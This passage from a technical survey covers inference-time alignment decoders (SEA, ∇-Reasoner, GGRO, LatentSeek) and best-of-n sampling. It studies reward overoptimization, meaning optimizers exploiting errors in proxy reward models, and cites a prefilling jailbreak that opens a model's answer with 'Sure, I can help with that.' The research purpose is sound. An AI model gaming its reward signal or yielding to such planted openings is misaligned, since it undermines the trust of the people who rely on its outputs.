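Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their values of g are 0, 1 and 4. The derivatives with respect to their logits are −0.32, 0.14 and 0.18, so the third token's logit rises fastest. If its weight were 0.0001, the derivative would be only about 0.0004. Plain gradient steps therefore rarely make a token likely if the model gave it a weight near zero.

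At the end, the decoder has to turn the weights back into tokens, and the resulting text may score worse than the blend did. The straight-through estimator narrows this gap by giving the scorer only the top token at each position, but computing the gradient as if the scorer had received the softmax weights. The scorer therefore always evaluates real text, though the gradient is approximate.

### Noisy steps on whole answers

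PPLM (2020) applied gradients to activations. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as following the gradient of a classifier for the desired attribute while leaving the language model's weights unchanged. COLD and MuCoLa instead revise a relaxed, continuous version of the whole text. They take noisy gradient steps to lower an energy function, a score that is low for text that meets the user's constraints. COLD works with vectors as long as the vocabulary, while MuCoLa uses smaller internal representations.

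Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, applied this approach to reward models. Their decoder, SEA, starts from an answer sampled from the base model and repeatedly updates its logits z:

new z = z + η × ∇[ log π(y) + β r(y) ] + random noise,

where η is the step size. With suitable noise and enough small steps, this procedure would sample from the reweighted distribution π(y) exp(β r(y)). SEA stops well before that, after 10 or 50 steps in the timed tests.

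On 520 harmful requests, a pretrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers 66.0% of the time. Choosing the highest-reward answer from 64 samples cut this to 43.9%, and SEA cut it to 5.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, 50 SEA steps took 9.2 seconds per answer, compared with 7.3 seconds for 64 samples.

SEA achieved much of this gain without the reward. When Yuan and colleagues ran a single copy of SEA on the 1B model without the reward term, the harmful rate still fell from 66.0% to 31.2%. They attribute this to random exploration. Another possibility is that the harm classifier labels incoherent text harmless. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, found that SEA often produced incoherent answers. In their tests on an 8B model, SEA reduced the rate of successful attacks from 54.0% to 42.2% but lowered the helpfulness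 score from 8.03 to 7.34 out of 10.

### Optimizing an answer but keeping one token

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, use gradients more cautiously. Their decoder minimizes

−β r(y) − log π(y),

so it has the same two terms as SEA, but it adds no noise. It works through the answer as follows:

1. The base model writes a complete answer, and the decoder records the logits at every position.
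2. The decoder takes 20 gradient steps on all these logits, using the straight-through estimator.
3. It samples only the next token from the changed logits. If this is the token the model had already chosen, the decoder moves to the next position.
4. If the token is different, the base model writes a new ending after it. The decoder keeps the new token only if the new answer has a higher reward.

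The decoder skips positions where the entropy or the gradient is small, which avoids 89% of the optimization. It stops revising once the model has written eight answers or endings.

Because the score covers the full answer, its gradient can carry information from later tokens back to earlier ones. In one example, a house bought for $80,000 rises in value by 150%. The model first wrote 80,000 × 1.5 as the new value. The gradient steps changed the multiplication sign to a plus, and a second revision completed the calculation as 80,000 + 80,000 × 1.5.

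The steps are small. The optimizer, AdamW, scales each step to roughly the learning rate, which falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so a logit moves by about 0.1 over 20 steps. At the sampling temperature of 0.5, that changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of roughly 1.5 at most.

| Model | Benchmark | Best of 8 | Majority vote over 8 | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 70.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
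| Qwen-2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 77.8% | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 18.3% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 52.2% | 54.8% | 55.8% |

∇-Reasoner beat best-of-8 in every comparison, but majority voting did better than ∇-Reasoner on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues also report that ∇-Reasoner makes up to 40% fewer model calls than sampling methods, but they count processing a whole answer in parallel as one call, the same as generating one token. ∇-Reasoner needed about 26 times as many arithmetic operations as best-of-8. Its running time was still similar in a simulation on eight high-end processors, at 152 seconds against 136 for 83 problems, because parallel work uses the hardware more fully.

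To show that the gradient helps, Wang and colleagues counted how often the reward model rejected a new candidate. It rejected 29% to 40% of ∇-Reasoner's candidates, compared with about 66% when sampling eight answers from scratch. The 66% follows from chance, since the k-th random sample beats all earlier ones with probability 1/k. But ∇-Reasoner's candidates also share an opening with the best answer so far, which may raise their scores even without the gradient. A better control would resample the same uncertain tokens from the unchanged logits.

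### Inserting tokens where the model is uncertain

Lin and Zhang's decoder, GGRO, uses gradients to choose single tokens. The base model generates text greedily until its next-token entropy passes a threshold, which ends the segment. The decoder then computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the segment's first token and uses it to pick the replacement expected to raise the reward most. The base model regenerates the rest of the segment after this "nudging" token. GGRO repeats this to produce up to eight versions, then keeps the one with the highest reward. The objective is the reward alone, with no likelihood term.

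The selection rule is printed with a minus sign, which would make it pick the token expected to lower the reward most. This contradicts the accompanying explanation, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with best-of-64 on an 8B Llama model. The safety test used a prefilling attack, which starts the model's answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help with that."

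| Measure | Unmodified model | Best of 64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Helpfulness, out of 10 | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

The safety gain is the largest, perhaps because the base model rarely recovers from the planted opening, which leaves few safe samples to choose from. GGRO took 28% as much time as best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, but 26% more time on the helpfulness test.

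Removing the gradient turns GGRO into best-of-n applied to segments. This raised the attack success rate from 26% to 38% but lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 54.0% to 52.9%, about two questions out of 210. These results don't show how much of the difference comes from the gradient's direction and how much from inserting an unusual token. Inserting random tokens instead would test that.

### Adjusting latent states for one question

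LatentSeek, which Li, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Seek in the Dark*, changes the vectors from which the model computes its logits. It starts from an ordinary answer and adjusts the vectors behind roughly the first 20% of its tokens. The objective is the expected reward, where the reward R is the model's own assessment of its answer, from −1 to 0. For the vector z behind token x, the update is

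new z = z + η × R × ∇ log π(x | z).

This is a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that needs the value of the reward but not its gradient. R is never positive, so each step makes the current tokens less likely, and the step is larger when the assessment is worse. Because each step uses only one answer, the reward affects how far the vectors move and when the search stops, but not the direction in which they move. The decoder stops when R passes a threshold or after about ten updates. It averaged fewer than two updates on grade-school and competition mathematics.

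Across five models, LatentSeek scored 83.3% on GSM8K, against 80.5% for best-of-n with a similar number of answers and 73.4% for a single answer. When the prompt asked for answers in JSON, LatentSeek scored 77.2%, best-of-n 62.0% and a single answer 61.6%. Formatting seems to explain part of this larger gap. The smallest model's single-answer accuracy was 68.1% with the first prompt but 15.3% with JSON, and for some models the reward included a term for correct formatting.

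Other researchers have reported weaker results for LatentSeek. Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, reran it on two models with two prompts each. Its average score over five benchmarks was lower than that of ordinary prompting in three of the four cases. In Yu and colleagues' tests with JSON answers, majority voting beat LatentSeek on all three benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much the update direction matters in GradCuit, their successor to LatentSeek. GradCuit inserts adjustable vectors at a middle layer, where they can influence every later token. Average accuracy was 60.5% with ordinary prompting, 62.0% with the inserted vectors left fixed, 64.2% when they moved in random directions, and 66.6% when they followed the policy gradient. Random movement therefore produced about half of the policy gradient's gain over fixed vectors.

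LTPO, a decoder by Ye and colleagues, optimizes a purely internal signal, the model's confidence in its predictions at placeholder tokens added to the prompt. At each step, it tries a random change ε to the placeholders' embeddings, then moves the embeddings along ε in proportion to the resulting confidence. The model generates no text until the optimization ends, so each step takes little compute. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.9% with unoptimized placeholders to 48.7%. Most of this increase came from three extra correct answers among 60 AIME problems, so it is weak evidence that confidence at the placeholders is a good guide to correct answers.

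### How far a gradient can reach

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong output. Attackers often use the network's gradient to find the alteration. In image recognition, the change can be too small for people to see.

Gradient steps are so effective because they make many small changes push the score in the same direction. Suppose an input has d adjustable numbers and the score is equally sensitive to each. If every number changes by the same tiny amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes in proportion to √d. If every change follows the gradient, the effects add up in proportion to d. A 100-token answer with 4,096 numbers per token has d = 409,600, so a gradient step changes the score roughly 640 times as much as a typical random step of the same size.

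A reward model learns from ordinary answers, so its scores for very unusual ones may be meaningless. Wang and colleagues warn that an optimizer can drift away from the text on which the reward model is reliable. Selection can drift less, because the base model writes every candidate. Choosing from 64 samples can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most 64, or 4.2 nats. In an example from Yuan and colleagues covering some 50 token positions, SEA's final distributions had a KL divergence from the initial ones of about 5 in most positions and close to 8 in later ones. The whole answer therefore moved much further from its starting point than selection from 64 samples would allow.

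The danger also depends on whether the decoder differentiates the scorer. SEA, ∇-Reasoner and GGRO do, so the gradient can lead them directly to outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly. LatentSeek uses only the reward's value, so it has no direct information about where the scorer's errors are. It can still produce text unlike the base model's. One solution began "Let find this, let'll more understand it" but reached the right answer.

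### Whether quality fell as optimization increased

Each method's developers measured true quality as well as the proxy, but few tests increased the optimization pressure very far.

| Method | What the test increased | Effect on true quality |
|---|---|---|
| SEA | Steps, from 10 to 50 | Harmful answers went from 4.0% to 3.9% |
| ∇-Reasoner | Number of answers written, with 20 gradient steps throughout | Accuracy stayed above best-of-n for the same number of model calls |
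| GGRO | Versions per segment, from 1 to 8 | Accuracy rose steadily |
| LatentSeek | Number of updates | Accuracy rose, levelled off, then rose again |
| LatentSeek | Share of the answer optimized, from 10% to 80% | Accuracy eventually fell for most models |

The last row comes closest to showing a hacking threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with 20% of the answer optimized and worst with 80%. Li and colleagues note that changing too many vectors can produce incoherent text, which the model then scores unreliably. But without the rewards for each setting, we can't tell whether the proxy reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

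SEA's results on 200 grade-school problems suggest that the relation between reward and accuracy can weaken. Increasing best-of-n from 8 to 64 samples raised the average reward by 3.0 points and accuracy from 42.5% to 57.0%. SEA's average reward was 5.5 points higher than best-of-64's, but its accuracy was only 58.0%. On 200 harder problems, SEA had a higher reward than best-of-64, and its accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 16.0%. Yuan and colleagues report that SEA's reward hacking is no more severe than best-of-n's.

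Lin and Zhang make the stronger claim that GGRO is more resistant to reward hacking than best-of-n. They gave both methods increasing amounts of computing time on MMLU-Pro. Best-of-n's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward rose sharply. GGRO's accuracy kept improving, and its reward levelled off after a moderate rise.

This supports using GGRO instead of a large best-of-n when time is limited. It doesn't show that gradients resist hacking, because the comparison matched running time and not reward, so GGRO may have avoided the decline by optimizing less. Another of Lin and Zhang's experiments also suggests this. Segments found with the gradient had higher rewards than segments sampled without it, so the gradient itself adds optimization pressure. The moderate rewards are more likely due to the small number of versions per segment. Comparing accuracy at equal reward, with and without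 the gradient, would show whether gradients resist hacking.

### What the safeguards restrain

The likelihood term penalizes text that the base model finds improbable. A token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the penalty, so the reward has to rise by at least 13.8/β to compensate. This discourages nonsense at low β, but a large scoring error can outweigh it at high β. The term also gives no protection against wrong answers that are fluent. In SEA's safety test on the 1B model, removing the term raised the harmful rate from 5.6% to 12.7%. It also lowered the average reward, so the term had been helping the optimizer reach higher rewards.

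Converting the result to tokens prevents the decoder from returning a blend of words that only the scorer can process, but the decoder can still return strange sequences of real tokens. How much of the answer the base model then rewrites matters more. ∇-Reasoner keeps one optimized token at a time and has the base model write a new ending, so the final answer contains at most seven replaced tokens. The base model also writes GGRO's segments, apart from their first tokens. Both methods are therefore closer to selection than to free optimization of a whole answer.

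∇-Reasoner protects against failed gradient steps by restoring the old token when the new one leads to an answer with a lower reward. But the same reward model provides the gradient and scores the answer, so an answer that gets a higher reward because of the model's errors passes the check. Catching that answer requires a scorer with different errors or a direct test of correctness.

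## Sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one

Best-of-n samples n complete answers to the same prompt from a base model and returns the highest-scoring one unchanged. If a reward model does the scoring, the decoder needs only the base model's text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that developers use it widely even though it can overoptimize.

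### How far selection moves the output

Suppose no two answers have the same score. Each answer then has a percentile u between 0 and 1, its rank among all the answers the base model might give. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The winner of n samples has a percentile below u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the winner's density, n u^(n−1), and two results follow:

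average percentile of the winner = n / (n + 1)

KL divergence from the base model = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The second result is the average of the log density, log n + (n − 1) log u, where log u averages −1/n for the winner. The last column of the table also assumes normally distributed scores.

| n | Winner's average percentile | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
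|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5 | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Most of the gain in score comes from the first few samples. Sampling 16 answers raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations, and the next 984 add only 1.47. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between reward and the resources needed to generate answers.

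The KL divergence from the base model grows with the logarithm of n, so at large n each doubling adds about 0.7 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers, and reaching 20 takes about 1.3 billion. SEA, the gradient-based decoder, moved about 5 nats at most of the token positions in a single short answer. Best-of-n therefore takes little compute for small shifts from the base model but far more for large ones.

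If the answers were ranked by a fixed scoring function unrelated to quality, keeping the highest-scoring one would give the same percentiles and the same KL divergence, but true quality would not change on average.

The KL formula overstates how far best-of-n sampling moves from the base model when many answers tie. Suppose the score only records whether code passes a test, and 1% of the base model's answers pass. Best-of-1,000 almost always returns a passing answer, but its KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. Once the pool reliably contains a passing answer, more samples change the output distribution very little.

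### Softer versions of the choice

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-n, which is the sampling-importance-resampling procedure from the first section with λ in place of β. The decoder draws one of the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If four candidates score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the best one has a 25% chance of being drawn at λ = 0, 72% at λ = 5 and 99.7% at λ = 20. As λ grows without limit, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

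For a fixed λ, the output distribution approaches the exponentially reweighted distribution as the pool size n grows, so it doesn't keep moving further from the base model. If the scores are percentiles and λ is 5, the KL divergence from the base model approaches 0.65 nats, about the same as for best-of-4. Ordinary best-of-10,000 has a divergence of 8.2 nats. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, this method requires choosing λ as well as n.

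Soft best-of-n is equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise to each answer's score and keeping the answer with the highest total. *ExpBoN* (2026) uses noise from an exponential distribution instead. Combined with a faster method of generating text, it reached comparable accuracy with substantially less computation.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proposed best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting, μ. The decoder draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one answer, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging over the random n gives the winner's percentile the density

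(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1)).

The reweighting rule would produce just the exponential part if the score were the percentile u. The factor 1 + μu changes slowly by comparison, so the two distributions are close. When Khalaf and colleagues matched them to the same average score, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model was at most 0.007 nats above the optimum. This result assumes uniformly distributed scores, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also points out. Converting raw scores to percentiles makes them uniform, but it changes the objective from the average score to the average percentile.

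Ordinary best-of-n is nearly as good by this measure. Under the same assumption, its KL divergence exceeds the optimum by at most about 0.02 nats (at n = 3), and by only 0.002 at n = 16. Best-of-Poisson's practical advantage is that μ can take any value, so the optimization pressure can change smoothly instead of jumping from one answer to two. It is less consistent, though. At μ = 3 the decoder generates four answers on average, but 5% of the time it generates only one. Overall, its highest-scoring answer averages the 77th percentile, compared with the 80th for best-of-4.

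### Letting a large reward model play the human

To measure overoptimization directly, researchers would need people to judge an enormous number of answers. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense with an artificial setup:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Its score, called the gold score, counted as true quality.
2. This gold model compared pairs of answers and labelled the better one.
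3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as proxies.
4. The researchers optimized answers against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

They described the results with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

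reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d).

The gold score here is the gain over the base model. α controls the early gain, and β controls the eventual decline. This β is unrelated to the optimization pressure in earlier formulas. Each method and each proxy has its own fitted values of α and β.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a good reason to measure distance by a square root. It proves that if true quality is normally distributed across the base model's answers, with standard deviation σ, no method that moves K nats from the base model can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). If the score measured true quality perfectly, best-of-1,000 would gain 3.24σ, close to the limit of 3.44σ. Average quality would therefore rise in nearly a straight line with d, and the term −βd² describes how far an imperfect proxy falls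 below that line.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or n near 148.

| n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the maximum gain with about a ninth of the computation needed to reach the peak, and best-of-1,000 still achieves 95%. Quality would not fall back to the base model's level until n reached about 24 million. In this example, generating too many answers wastes a lot of computation before it lowers quality much.

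The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than a good fit to existing data. Gao and his coauthors chose the formula before collecting any results beyond 6 nats (roughly n = 1,000), so its curve at larger n was a prediction.

### What changed the curves

Larger proxies held up better under optimization. As their size increased, β fell smoothly for both methods, so the decline was weaker.

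More comparisons also helped, but repeating the same ones made little difference. A reward model at chance has a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered this to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

These smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look quite different. Gao and his coauthors give the answers that scored highest under a proxy with 12 million parameters for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and some of them appear below.

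| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy rated the tornado far above the sponge, and the gold score fell. But the gold model was also wrong, since it scored the pothole above the correct answer. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it can't detect errors the two share. Gao and his coauthors acknowledge that similarities between reward models could make the results differ from those with real people.

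### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights rather than choosing among its answers, and its formula uses log d where the best-of-n formula uses d. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak would be at d ≈ 20, a KL divergence of about 400 nats. This example shows how slowly the logarithmic penalty grows, but it is not a forecast, because the two methods have different coefficients.

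The formula can't be exact near the base model, because it makes the first gains infinitely steep. Gao and his coauthors tried alternatives without this flaw, but one extrapolated much worse and another needed an extra fitted parameter for little benefit.

In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reach overoptimization. One likely reason is that training can change a model's style or wording in ways that add to the divergence without affecting its score. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same optimization pressure under the two methods.

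The methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

Two other findings concern training alone. At a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it worked much like stopping the run early. The researchers also trained generating models of two sizes. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but overoptimized by about the same amount.

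### Tests with checkable answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common trend in which best-of-n performance rises and then falls. Experimenters can test for this without a gold model by using mathematics problems, because they can check the final answer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) generated about 20,000 answers per question with several base models. They then simulated best-of-n by repeatedly drawing n of these answers, with n up to 8,192.

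One experiment used OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, to choose among n sampled answers to GSM8K problems. As n grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the OASST score of the chosen answers kept rising. This is overoptimization measured against correct answers instead of another reward model's scores.

Stronger reward models gave very different results. The table shows how much best-of-8,192 changed accuracy relative to a single sample, so a gain of 100% means accuracy doubled.

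| Base model | Benchmark | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma-based, 2B | Llama-based, 3B | ArmoRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | GSM8K | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | GSM8K | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini | MATH | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |

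Every cell uses the same n, which corresponds to about 8 nats if scores don't tie, but the result for Mistral-7B on GSM8K ranges from a 12% loss to a 64% gain. The quality of the reward model mattered far more here than any fixed limit on n could. The 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the 8-billion-parameter one on MATH, so size doesn't fully explain the differences.

The full curves show that in some cases accuracy never declined as n grew. A gain at n = 8,192 alone would not establish this, because accuracy could have peaked higher at a smaller n. Huang and colleagues suggest that in these cases the base model's answers resembled the text on which the reward model was reliable. They also note that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer might change the results.

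### Varying the proxy's training data

Khalaf and colleagues reused the gold-model design with open models. The answers came from an existing dataset in which a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had responded 12,600 times to each of 1,000 prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, provided the gold scores. The proxy reward models had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In half of the conditions, they made 25% of the comparison labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

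Each proxy scored the answers to 800 of the prompts. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell as n increased. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and stayed there as n grew. If a proxy consistently gave higher scores to worse answers, the best λ was 0, which ignores the proxy.

Khalaf and colleagues identify four shapes for the curve of true quality. Quality can rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline throughout, or decline and then improve. They prove that, under certain conditions, the curve for best-of-n or best-of-Poisson changes direction at most once.

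Another of their experiments shows how a rare scoring error can dominate selection. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy agree with true quality except at the top of the range, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5% of answers, a tuned soft best-of-n did 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. So small a region matters because each sample has a 5% chance of falling in it, so a pool of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one such answer.

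### Results with current reward models

Reward models have improved since these studies, and two 2026 papers tested newer ones. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they used 128 new prompts to find the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192.

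Gao and his coauthors had found no clean rule for the effect of data size, but Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gain closely followed a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a formula using √M and 57.1% for one using M. A formula using log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the statistical evidence favored √(log M) over log M only for the larger proxies.

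Either way, extra data brings diminishing returns. Doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 3%. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting, and when they used noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference. These results describe the height of the peak, but not how steeply quality fell afterwards or whether every proxy had reached its peak by n = 8,192.

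In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) tested six reward models that ranked near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They reused a dataset of 10,000 answers per problem, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and generating model in mathematics, formal proof and programming.

The dataset allows a comparison with perfect selection, which succeeds whenever the pool contains a correct answer. If a model is right 5% of the time, 99.4% of pools of 100 answers contain a correct one. The six reward models fell well short of perfect selection, and the gap often widened as n increased. Accuracy kept rising, levelled off or declined, depending on the setting. Declines were especially common with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

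Better reward models have therefore not eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n. However, the models that generated the answers in this test, which included Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were older than the reward models. This mismatch may have caused some of the scoring errors, and answers from a current model could give different curves.

The spread of the scores may help explain the declines. Correct answers scored higher on average than wrong ones in every setting that Yano and colleagues summarize, which is why a small n usually helps. But the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the highest score in a large pool could belong to a wrong answer.

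## Why more search can make the true result worse

### The winner's curse

In an auction where every bidder must estimate an item's value, the highest bid usually comes from someone who estimated too high, so the winner tends to overpay. This is the winner's curse, and Khalaf and colleagues apply it to decoders that select by score. The answer with the highest proxy score among many tends to be one whose score is too high.

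Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.51, so the highest score among 100 answers averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of that highest score.

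| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

As n grows, the winning score overstates quality by a larger amount, but average quality still rises. Larger errors only slow the improvement. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the best of 100 has an average quality of 0.79, which is still higher than that of the best of 10. The winner's curse explains why a winning score is a poor estimate of quality, but a decline in quality must have another cause.

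### Light and heavy error tails

One possible cause is the error's tail, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. Suppose half the base model's answers are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. A good answer scores s when its error is s − 1, and a bad answer scores s when its error is s. The odds that an answer scoring s is good are therefore the error's density at s − 1 divided by its density at s. The table gives the resulting probability for three error distributions.

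| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

The normal density falls by a larger factor with each unit of error, so at high scores the extra unit that a bad answer needs, compared with a good answer, becomes extremely improbable. The Laplace density falls by the same factor with every unit, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no information. Student's t has a heavy tail, meaning its density eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about whether the answer is good.

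Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this pattern holds generally when quality is bounded and the error is independent of quality. As n grows, the quality of the best-of-n answer approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace, and approaches the base model's average if they are heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for quality without an upper bound. They consider all answers that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of these answers approaches the base model's average, because extreme scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. Extreme selection then loses everything that moderate selection gained, but it ends up no worse than picking an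 answer at random. If the error's tail is light enough, average quality instead grows without limit.

The decline may start too late for an experiment to detect. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 512 samples, using six correlations between score and quality. With Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell at all six correlations, though the decline was later and smaller when the correlation was stronger. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the tail is much thinner but still heavy, quality was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

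The evidence suggests that real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 short texts and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were approximately normal. They also used an optimizer to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but Llama would generate it with a probability of about e^−1340, so a sampling decoder would practically never find it.

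A sample of 16,000 can't show what happens in rarer cases, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also note that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

Best-of-n is partly protected against heavy-tailed errors because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. Suppose one answer in a billion has a mistaken score of 1,000, and ordinary answers score about 0. Raising that answer's probability to 1% raises the average score to about 10, but the KL divergence from the base model is only 0.15 nats. A KL penalty would hardly discourage this change, but best-of-n would need about ten million samples to return the answer 1% of the time. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of tails the average best-of-n score grows no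 faster than a power of log n, and concludes that best-of-n avoids severe forms of this failure. The proof limits only the proxy score, so true quality could still fall.

### When bad answers have larger errors

If errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, quality can fall even with normal distributions. Yano and colleagues analyse a case in which right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. The highest of n normal values lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Right answers therefore start with a fixed advantage in the mean, while the advantage of wrong answers in spread keeps growing. The two balance at roughly

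n = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ).

With a gap of 1 between the means, this is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. A modest change in the spread of the scores can thus determine whether the decline begins almost at once or at a point few decoders would ever reach. The formula only approximates when the best wrong answer scores as high as the best right one, and accuracy may peak at a different point.

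Beyond that point, accuracy falls toward zero, which is worse than a random pick. Gui and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with continuous quality. When the errors were largest for the worst answers, best-of-n did worse than random selection in at least one setting. In one setting where quality declined, the score still ranked pairs of answers correctly about 83% of the time.

### A score that fails only at the top

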